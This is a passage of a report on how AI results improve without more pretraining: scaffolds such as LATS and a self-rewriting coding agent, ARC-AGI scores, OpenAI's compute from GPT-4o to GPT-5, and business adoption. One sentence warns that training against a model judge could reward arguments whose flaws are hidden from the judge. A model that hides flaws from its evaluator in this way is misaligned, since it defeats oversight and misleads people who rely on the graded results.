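One example from Davidson and colleagues is LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), a scaffold in which the model writes a program, tests it, estimates how promising each attempt is, and returns to the better ones with notes on earlier failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with only a few solved examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved the result by more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated up to 2024, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. However, LATS also used about 80 times as much inference compute, and this extra compute is needed for every problem.

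Most of the enhancements reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Some of these involved fine-tuning, which typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. The increase in inference compute ranged from none to a hundredfold or more.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers and don't put much confidence in any single one. Their estimate of a gain of about 400 for LATS on a question-answering test comes from a line through two data points. Enhancements also tend to help with only some tasks, whereas more training compute helps with almost everything. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 at arithmetic and factual questions, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. It was no better at translation, even though one of its tools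 was a translator.

Compute-equivalent gains are also very high wherever extra training compute adds little. A 2023 CSET report by Lohn, co-author of the 2022 forecast, gives an example. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to about 75 per cent. On the same trend, a $1 billion model would reach only about 80 per cent and a $1 trillion model 90 per cent. If a dollar always bought the same compute, a scaffold that took the $10 million model from 65 to 80 per cent would have a compute-equivalent gain of 100, for an improvement of 15 points. Lohn reports that record pass rates had already exceeded the trend because people had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

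### A coding agent that rewrites itself

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in existing software. Each task gives the agent a Python codebase and a description of the problem, and the agent has to find and edit the right files. A model without a scaffold can't open those files, so the useful comparison is between a simple scaffold and a better one.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had an agent improve its own scaffold while its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen. The agent began with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an earlier version of the agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version analysed the logs of its own attempts at SWE-bench, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system tested the result on 10 to 200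 tasks and kept every version that could still edit code. The method resembles FunSearch's, but it evolves the scaffold instead of a mathematical program.

The best version could view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose among them. Better editing tools add little to the cost of running the agent, but repeated attempts multiply it. The search took about two weeks and, Zhang and colleagues say, incurred significant fees. They then ran other models in the original and evolved scaffolds.

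| Model | SWE-bench, original scaffold | SWE-bench, evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (present during the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did no better in the original scaffold. Its score tripled in the evolved scaffold. The older model in the evolved scaffold also did far better than the newer model in the original one. The newer model gained more from the evolved scaffold than the older one did, so a better scaffold doesn't necessarily become less useful as models improve.

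The rise from 20 to 50 per cent probably overstates the gain a little, because when many versions are tested on a small set of tasks, the best score is partly luck. On Polyglot, a second coding test, the best version scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7 per cent on the full test, where the original agent had scored 14.2 per cent.

Some of the gain also came from catching up with known practice. On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold was about as good as the best verified open-source human-designed agent and worse than the leading commercial ones. Later models may need less help. By one informal account, Claude Opus 4 scored 67 per cent with only a command line and 74 per cent with a fuller scaffold, a gain of seven points instead of 30. Work on self-modifying agents has continued anyway. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes successors such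 as Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Twenty-nine attempts at one puzzle

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a scaffold that held the highest verified score on the benchmark in February 2026. It collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle, 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some requests present the grids as text, some present them as a picture, and others ask for a program that carries out the puzzle's rule. This is meant to make the answers more varied, because on the hardest puzzles most answers share the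 same mistake. Land found that detailed reasoning instructions and rounds of revision made the answers more alike and the results worse.

Voting fails on such puzzles, so Land put all the answers and their reasoning into one long prompt and had three copies of GPT-5.2 each choose the best two. On the public puzzles, this got seven more of the 167 grids right than voting would have, and it accounted for 13 per cent of the total cost. An earlier judge had scored each answer for logical consistency, but an answer can follow logically from the examples and still miss the intended rule.

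| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Poetiq's scaffold on Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's scaffold, mainly on GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land's scaffold scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 at about 20 times the cost. Each additional point cost about $1.85 per task, compared with 5 cents when GPT-5.2 went from high to extra-high reasoning. The scaffold was still better value than GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost nearly $14 more per task for 1.3 more points. Failed requests and retries may have raised Land's cost, since his own run on the public puzzles scored 76.1 per cent for $19.69 a task.

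Land submitted the system in December 2025. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 90.4 per cent without any such scaffold. Land had already written that models released after his submission had narrowed the gap with his system at a fraction of the cost, and that the best single model would probably keep gaining on any fixed combination.

### Unfamiliar games and discarded reasoning

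In ARC-AGI-3 the puzzles are small games. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of possible actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives the score for each level as

score = (human actions / agent actions)²

with a cap of 1.15. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 per cent on the level. One that takes 26 per cent more scores 63 per cent, so quite a large gap in scores can come from a modest difference in play.

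When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize ran them all in the same minimal program, without tools, to compare the models rather than the software developers build around them. But this program held some models back, as OpenAI found when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score.

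OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low initial score to two features of the program running it. The program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The program also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the program to keep the reasoning and to summarise old text instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

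ARC Prize later made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra, on games it doesn't publish. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the costs are for the whole test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard program | Cost | OpenAI's memory settings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
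| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

At maximum effort, the memory settings added 36 points and reduced the cost by a third. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with OpenAI's settings but without reasoning scored 34 points more than Astra at maximum effort in the standard program. TNW also warns against the comparison many news reports made between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the unpublished games, because Sol's figure comes from the standard program. The fair comparison is with Astra's score in that program, 62.7 per cent.

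Astra's score improved without any change to the model, but the improvement doesn't reveal much unused ability. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding program, Codex, already had both settings on. Ordinary users were therefore already getting the benefit that ARC Prize's test had lacked.

More elaborate scaffolds produced larger gains. In *Schema* (2026), the agent writes a program that predicts what each action will do, checks the program against the record of past moves, and uses it to plan ahead. The record works as a verifier because a wrong program will usually mispredict the result of at least one past move. Across four set-ups with Claude and GPT models, Schema raised scores on the public games from 1.2–20.2 per cent to 86.1–99.2 per cent.

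Nvidia built similar scaffolds. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports results for two generations of OpenAI model, and Nvidia says its AVO system scored 100 per cent with Claude Opus 5. The table lists these results beside the scores from simpler programs.

| Model | Standard program | OpenAI's memory settings | Nvidia's scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – | 50.2% (public games) |
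| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% (public games) | 85.1% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | 100% (Nvidia's claim) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | – |

Changing the scaffold and changing the model both made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 72 points higher on the public games with Nvidia's scaffold than with the standard program. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra in the standard program added 55 points. The newer OpenAI model scored higher with either kind of scaffold.

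The public games are a weak test of a scaffold, because its designers can study them. The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, inside a hand-made scaffold, scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark. By that standard, Astra's 99.9 per cent is better evidence of general ability than the scores in the last column.

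A small change can also be general. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tests a change to only the instruction on when the agent should hand back control. The change raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points with two models at different levels of effort.

### Free gains and paid ones

A scaffold can improve results just by removing an obstacle. OpenAI's memory settings did this by no longer discarding the model's reasoning, and Land's choice of format did it too. He tried nine ways of writing the grids as text and found that a poor choice lowered performance by about 10 per cent compared with plain comma-separated values. Such gains are attractive when training compute is fixed, but each is available only once.

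Most of the other gains, including those from LATS and Land's scaffold, cost money each time someone uses the model. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, the agents with higher average scores also cost more to run, for every model and level of effort. But the price can fall. If inference became ten times cheaper, Land's $39 puzzle would cost about $4. Stopping early can also limit the cost. Land's scaffold does this when the first answers agree, and it scored 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an older and easier set of puzzles, for $11.40 a task.

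The Darwin Gödel Machine has a third kind of cost, the two-week search. Its users run the search once and can then use other models in the resulting program. The search would add almost nothing to the cost per task if the program ran millions of times, but it would make little sense for a single difficult problem.

### How much is left to gain

Some researchers think that existing models have a great deal of undiscovered ability because nobody has looked for long enough. A base model usually leads for less than a year, and researchers have little reason to keep working with it once a better one appears. On this view, the last models that the field explored thoroughly were ResNet-50, the image network from the retina experiments, and BERT, a language model from 2018, which thousands of researchers studied for years. Nobody knows how much a similar effort would get out of a current model.

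Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning has already brought out most of the abilities that were easy to reach, and that many of the remaining failures come from shallow reasoning, which better tools won't fix. They also consider scaffold work a poor use of effort. METR put a lot of effort into scaffolds for its own tests, and by the sceptics' account it gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better models. Good ideas also tend to become part of the models themselves. Asking a model to think step by step began as a prompt and became part of training, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects the same to happen to the best scaffold ideas.

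The dates of the results support the sceptics on timing. A single model passed Land's scaffold within about seven months of its submission. Nvidia reported 85.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and Astra scored 99.9 per cent in September with only general memory settings. It is harder to show that developers absorbed the scaffolds. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that targeted training may explain part of Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3, since independent tests found narrower gains, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it does.

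The size of the gains supports the view that existing models have unused ability. Schema scored 34 to 41 points more than Claude Code and Codex did with the same models. Developers work hard to improve those commercial products, so this gap is better evidence than a comparison with ARC Prize's minimal program, though it too comes from the public games. GPT-5.5 in Nvidia's scaffold also scored more than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 did in the standard program. But sceptics ask whether an old model can match a new one when both have the same scaffold, and GPT-5.5 scored 35 points less than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used Nvidia's.

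The sceptics' argument about timing depends on better models continuing to arrive. While models improve every few months, a team may reasonably wait for the next one. If training compute stopped growing, new models would probably bring smaller improvements, and spending months on a scaffold would look much more worthwhile. Developers could also keep fine-tuning models to work the way good scaffolds make them work.

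The model's limits would remain if scaling halted. One of Land's puzzles shows shapes that a person might see as spaceships, with coloured particles at the exhaust end that have to move to the nose. All 29 candidate answers were wrong, so the judges had no right answer to choose. ARC-AGI-3 is also unusually suited to scaffolds, because its rules never change and every action gets an immediate response. An agent that runs a shop has neither advantage, and developers have put far less work into scaffolds for such jobs than into those for programming. Large gains may still be available there, or they may be much harder to get. Finding out would require working with one model for years, which no leading developer has yet had a reason to do.

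## OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI came closer than most developers to staying with one generation of base models for a long time. Its best models improved a great deal between May 2024 and August 2025, although outside estimates suggest that their pretraining hardly grew. Midway through that period, it also released GPT-4.5, a model with far more pretraining that can be compared with the others.

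The table gives their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of benchmark results.

| Model | Release | Index | Gain on the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |

About two-thirds of the 21-point rise came with o1, part of OpenAI's first family of reasoning models. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Gains fell from roughly two points a month before o1 to roughly one after it. Equal increases on the index may not represent equal gains in ability, so this is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

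### What lies under o1, o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI has disclosed little about the base models behind these systems, so most of what outsiders believe about them is inference. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1. It says o3 could plausibly have started from GPT-4o too, but may well have come from the later GPT-4.1. There is even less evidence about GPT-5. In a February 2025 post, reproduced on the page *GPT 5*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5 as a system that would combine much of the company's technology, including o3.

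Two claims in the press suggest that GPT-5 had no newly pretrained base model. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, wrote that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o. They gave no source, and the article praises Google's chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* dates the first new base model after GPT-4.5 to April 2026. The two accounts are consistent if GPT-4.5 doesn't count as widely deployed.

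The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train and GPT-4o 3.8×10²⁵, but it inferred the second figure from GPT-4o's benchmark scores. On models whose compute is known, that method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4o may have used no more compute than GPT-4. OpenAI's own loss figures, in which thezvi found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, are better evidence that pretraining did not advance.

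### Learning from right and wrong answers

To make o1, OpenAI fine-tuned a base model on examples of written-out reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. This works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or code that has to pass tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One common version of the method then compares each attempt with the average:

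Aᵢ = rᵢ − average of r

Training makes the tokens of attempt i more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so Aᵢ is 0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, Aᵢ is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from that problem. The base model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before reinforcement learning can make it solve that problem reliably.

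The model learns when to reason at length without being shown. Attempts that include checking a step or abandoning a failed approach tend to be right more often, so training makes them more common. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* adds that models trained this way stay coherent for longer, which lets them plan and use tools such as search engines.

Reinforcement learning gives a model little information for the compute it uses. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, but in reinforcement learning the model may generate thousands of tokens and get a single signal of whether its answer was right or wrong. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

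Reinforcement learning was still cheap at first, because models needed so little of it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that DeepSeek used about 6×10²³ FLOP, costing around $1 million, for the reinforcement learning of R1, a model about as good as o1. That was a fifth of the compute used to pretrain R1's base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which had similar scores, needed less than 1 per cent of its base model's pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed less than 0.01 per cent. However, Nvidia and Microsoft had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other reasoning models, so they benefited from the training of those models.

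### GPT-4.5 and the return on pretraining

OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread training across several clusters of chips because no single cluster was large enough.

Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 40 per cent of that. That would put the total between 9×10²⁵ and 6×10²⁶ FLOP, which fits a tenfold increase on GPT-4. Epoch AI's list of large models gives only 6.4×10²⁵, but that figure is also inferred from benchmark scores, so it leaves out any compute that didn't raise them.

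The extra pretraining seems to have worked about as well as expected from earlier models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other, then extended it to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. This is one author's calculation, and it compares models from different companies, but it counts against the common view that GPT-4.5 showed pretraining had stopped working.

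GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because of its price. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and ten times as much per output token. It was also weak at coding, the most valuable market. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

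Reasoning models had meanwhile achieved a similar improvement with much less additional training compute. Using the compute-equivalent gain described in the previous section, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Across the mathematics and science tests it examined, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from one to a hundred. o1's gains probably required less than 20 per cent more training compute.

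### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute

Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend. It would take 100,000 H100 chips about eleven months to do that much computation at 35 per cent of their peak speed.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI built GPT-5 by taking a smaller model and applying as much reinforcement learning as it could. Before September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. New techniques then let them cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could match the result with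 $20 million and $2 million.

OpenAI might have got an even better model by applying the same training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive on a larger model. It also needs good problems, which people have to collect or design. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model would also have been cheaper to run, although Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

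This account is plausible, but it rests on estimates and on guesses about the company's motives. It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A company with a fixed supply of compute might not have found the recipe so soon.

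### One kind of scaling in place of another

Whether this progress came without scaling up training depends on the model. At o3's launch, OpenAI showed a chart in which o3 had ten times o1's training compute. Epoch AI thinks the chart counts only reinforcement learning, because a version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scored about 25 per cent on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. A model with so little total training could hardly have scored that high.

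By a rough calculation, the compute used for reinforcement learning may have grown a hundredfold from o1 to GPT-5. Suppose that o1 used as much as DeepSeek-R1, that o3 used ten times as much as o1, and that GPT-5 used ten times as much as o3, as Ord infers from its efficiency. Reinforcement learning would then have used about 1.6 per cent of GPT-4o's estimated training compute for o1, 16 per cent for o3 and 160 per cent for GPT-5. The last figure may be too high, since Ord doubted in November 2025 that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute had quite matched its pretraining compute.

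This report counts fine-tuning as reuse only when it takes little compute, so o1 qualifies and GPT-5 probably doesn't. Even on the high figure, GPT-5's total training compute would be only about 2.6 times GPT-4o's. Fifteen months of growth at the usual four to five times a year would have multiplied it by about 6 to 7.5. OpenAI's training compute therefore grew more slowly than the industry trend, and the model that needed the least extra training had the largest gain on the index.

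That gain did require much more inference compute. Ord compared Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was probably the same model with reasoning training added. At equal length, the newer model's answers were only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

Epoch AI studied the same pair of models and credited training and longer reasoning about equally. The two estimates may differ because they count different things as training. Epoch AI compared the models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking switched off, but it still wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model, so some of the gain Epoch AI attributes to training may be due to longer answers. By either estimate, a large part of the improvement requires extra computation for every question.

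### The exchange rate between training and thinking

Ord also used OpenAI's charts to estimate what each kind of compute buys. In the chart for o1, a hundred times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. In the middle of the range, his rule of thumb amounts to

score ≈ constant + 30 · log₁₀(inference compute) + 15 · log₁₀(reinforcement-learning compute)

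with the score in percentage points. Ten times as much reinforcement learning adds about 15 points, the same as roughly three times as much inference compute. The later chart for o1 and o3 fits this well, with a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning. On another chart, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same result. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on tests of coding and science.

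For a company with hundreds of millions of users, spending more on training once to cut running costs by two-thirds is well worth it as long as the extra training is cheap. It stops being cheap when reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
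| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above and, on Ord's figures, gives about the same improvement. Going from 1 to 10 per cent barely increases the total training budget, but the step beyond parity multiplies it by 5.5. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that its Grok 4 had already reached parity.

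### How long the growth could last

In May 2025, Epoch AI expected the compute used for reinforcement learning to reach the limit of total training compute within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Four months later, Epoch AI again expected the fast growth to last not much more than a year. Ord allowed for one or two more jumps from another tenfold or hundredfold increase, but expected cheap gains to end after that.

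Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much more compute after pretraining would help, and neither had a controlled experiment to draw on. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which for a model like Grok 4 would require five years of the world's electricity. He offers this figure as an educated guess, and it combines several rough conversion rates, one of them partly based on board games. Epoch AI thought that tripling the compute used after pretraining had been at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, which is a far larger benefit than Ord's estimate implies. But it was describing the period when the method was new, and the smaller index gains after o1 fit Ord's view of the later steps better.

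Taking chips from other users would not delay the limit for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Taking all the rest would have multiplied OpenAI's supply by seven to ten, enough for about one more row of the table.

A developer with a fixed training budget could still make a small gain by keeping its old base model and spending the entire budget on reinforcement learning. If the budget had previously been split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, this would double the reinforcement learning, which by Ord's rule would add between four and five points on a test like AIME. Better algorithms could add more. Epoch AI notes that much of the early progress may have come from improvements in data and methods, in which case it could continue after compute stopped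 growing. It also notes that progress is limited by the supply of suitable problems that are difficult, varied and possible to check, a limit that more chips don't remove.

### Beyond mathematics and code

A method that needs checkable answers may do little for tasks without them. The early evidence was mixed. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview, the first public version of o1, was almost no better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no gain on about 10 per cent of them, but gains of more than five percentage points on most of the others.

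The weakest results included those on a test of creative fiction and on GeoBench, in which a model has to work out where a photograph was taken. How easily answers can be checked can't fully explain these results, because a photograph's location is easy to check. GeoBench's difficulty probably lies in interpreting the picture. On AidanBench, which tests whether models can give original answers to open-ended questions, o1 and two versions of the small o3-mini did better than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was known for its writing and probably had more training compute.

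It is also easy to overstate how broad these gains are. Benchmark designers prefer questions with clear answers, so most of the tests resemble the problems the models trained on. A test of office writing or legal strategy needs human judges, who are slow and disagree.

Later results are just as uneven. In the radiology test described earlier, longer reasoning barely improved GPT-5's results. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the mathematics version of the index with 170, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1. Programming has had as much attention as mathematics and its results are often checkable, so a verifier doesn't guarantee equal progress. Many aspects of software engineering are also hard to score with a test, such as whether other programmers will be able to maintain the code.

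Developers have been trying to extend the method to tasks that are hard to verify. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's work on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs, involved general techniques for such tasks. Another language model can judge the answers, but training could then reward arguments whose flaws are hidden from the judge rather than fixed, as they were in some arguments from Google's AI co-mathematician. Epoch AI expected the benefits of reasoning to keep spreading but to remain largest where checking is easy, and the results since then give little reason to disagree.

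### Compute in the models of 2026

The near-standstill in pretraining ended in early 2026. OpenAI's loss figures began to fall much faster after February, and GPT-5.5, built on a new base model, followed in April. Epoch AI had predicted in 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger training runs, because the easy gains from reinforcement learning would run out while the company's supply of chips kept growing.

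The size of the new runs is mostly guesswork. A comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10²⁷ FLOP each for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The commenter started from the electricity available to each company in late 2025, assumed that one run could use 300 megawatts of it, and calculated what the corresponding chips could do in three months. This is a reasonable estimate of how much compute the companies could have used, but it doesn't show how much they did use. If the figure is right, GPT-5.5 used roughly ten times as much training compute as the high estimate for GPT-5 above.

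Public estimates of training compute for closed models of the GPT-4 era often relied on benchmark scores. That method doesn't work for reasoning models, which score higher when they reason for longer, even without additional training, so Epoch AI's list gives no figure for o1 or o3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) now estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses for research, training and inference, but it doesn't divide the total among models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain came from a better base model and how much from later training.

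## Existing models in workplaces

Businesses can get more out of AI even if the models never improve, because most firms use them little or not at all. This would be progress in use and output, but it would not add to what AI can do, apart from any abilities that better scaffolds brought out.

### The case that today's models are enough

*The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) argues that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could already transform large parts of the economy, and that people barely use what such models can do. Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had Astra turn Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a 3D game. He had Fable 5.1 reconstruct the writer Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues. He estimates that each project would have taken people weeks.

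He also said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that even if AI development stopped today, there would still be ten years of disruption. gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes a similar remark about white-collar work over "the next 5-10 years". These are guesses by someone who knows the field well, and he gives no calculation for them.

Mollick's projects are easier than most office work in one respect, because little depended on the results. In office work, a single misplaced payment may make a set of accounts useless. He also chose the projects, knew the subjects well enough to notice mistakes, and asked for second versions. He thinks most users don't bring this kind of knowledge to AI, so a firm can't get the same results just by buying subscriptions.

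Some people who expect much better models soon agree that current ones matter a great deal. thezvi writes in *The Three AI Pills* (2026) that AI would still be "Internet big" if it never improved beyond its current level.

A slower pace would also suit the companies that sell AI. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, points out that models have improved faster than customers can absorb them, and that a slowdown would give these companies time to reduce the overhang. He believes the concern for safety is sincere and treats this benefit as a side effect.

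### How many firms use AI

The best American figures come from the Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share rising from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in about three more years. Models were improving throughout those eleven months, so the figures don't show how fast adoption would grow without new models.

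Large firms are much more likely to use AI than smaller ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates recent average usage rates of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent for those with 20 to 49. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that use also varies by industry, from 39.7 per cent in the information sector to about 14 per cent in retail.

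Firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Of these firms, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales or finance.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they cover different groups. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey from November 2025 in which about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work, probably including some whose employers had not adopted it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of small businesses whose owners had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these businesses, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their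 main operations. Owners who sign up for business training are probably keener on new tools than most.

Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption, at least over a few months. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025 about 9 per cent of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and that about that share were using it at the end of June. The Census Bureau was then asking only about AI used to produce goods or services. It broadened the question to any business function in November 2025, so the older and newer figures don't form a continuous series.

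### Wider use without higher profits

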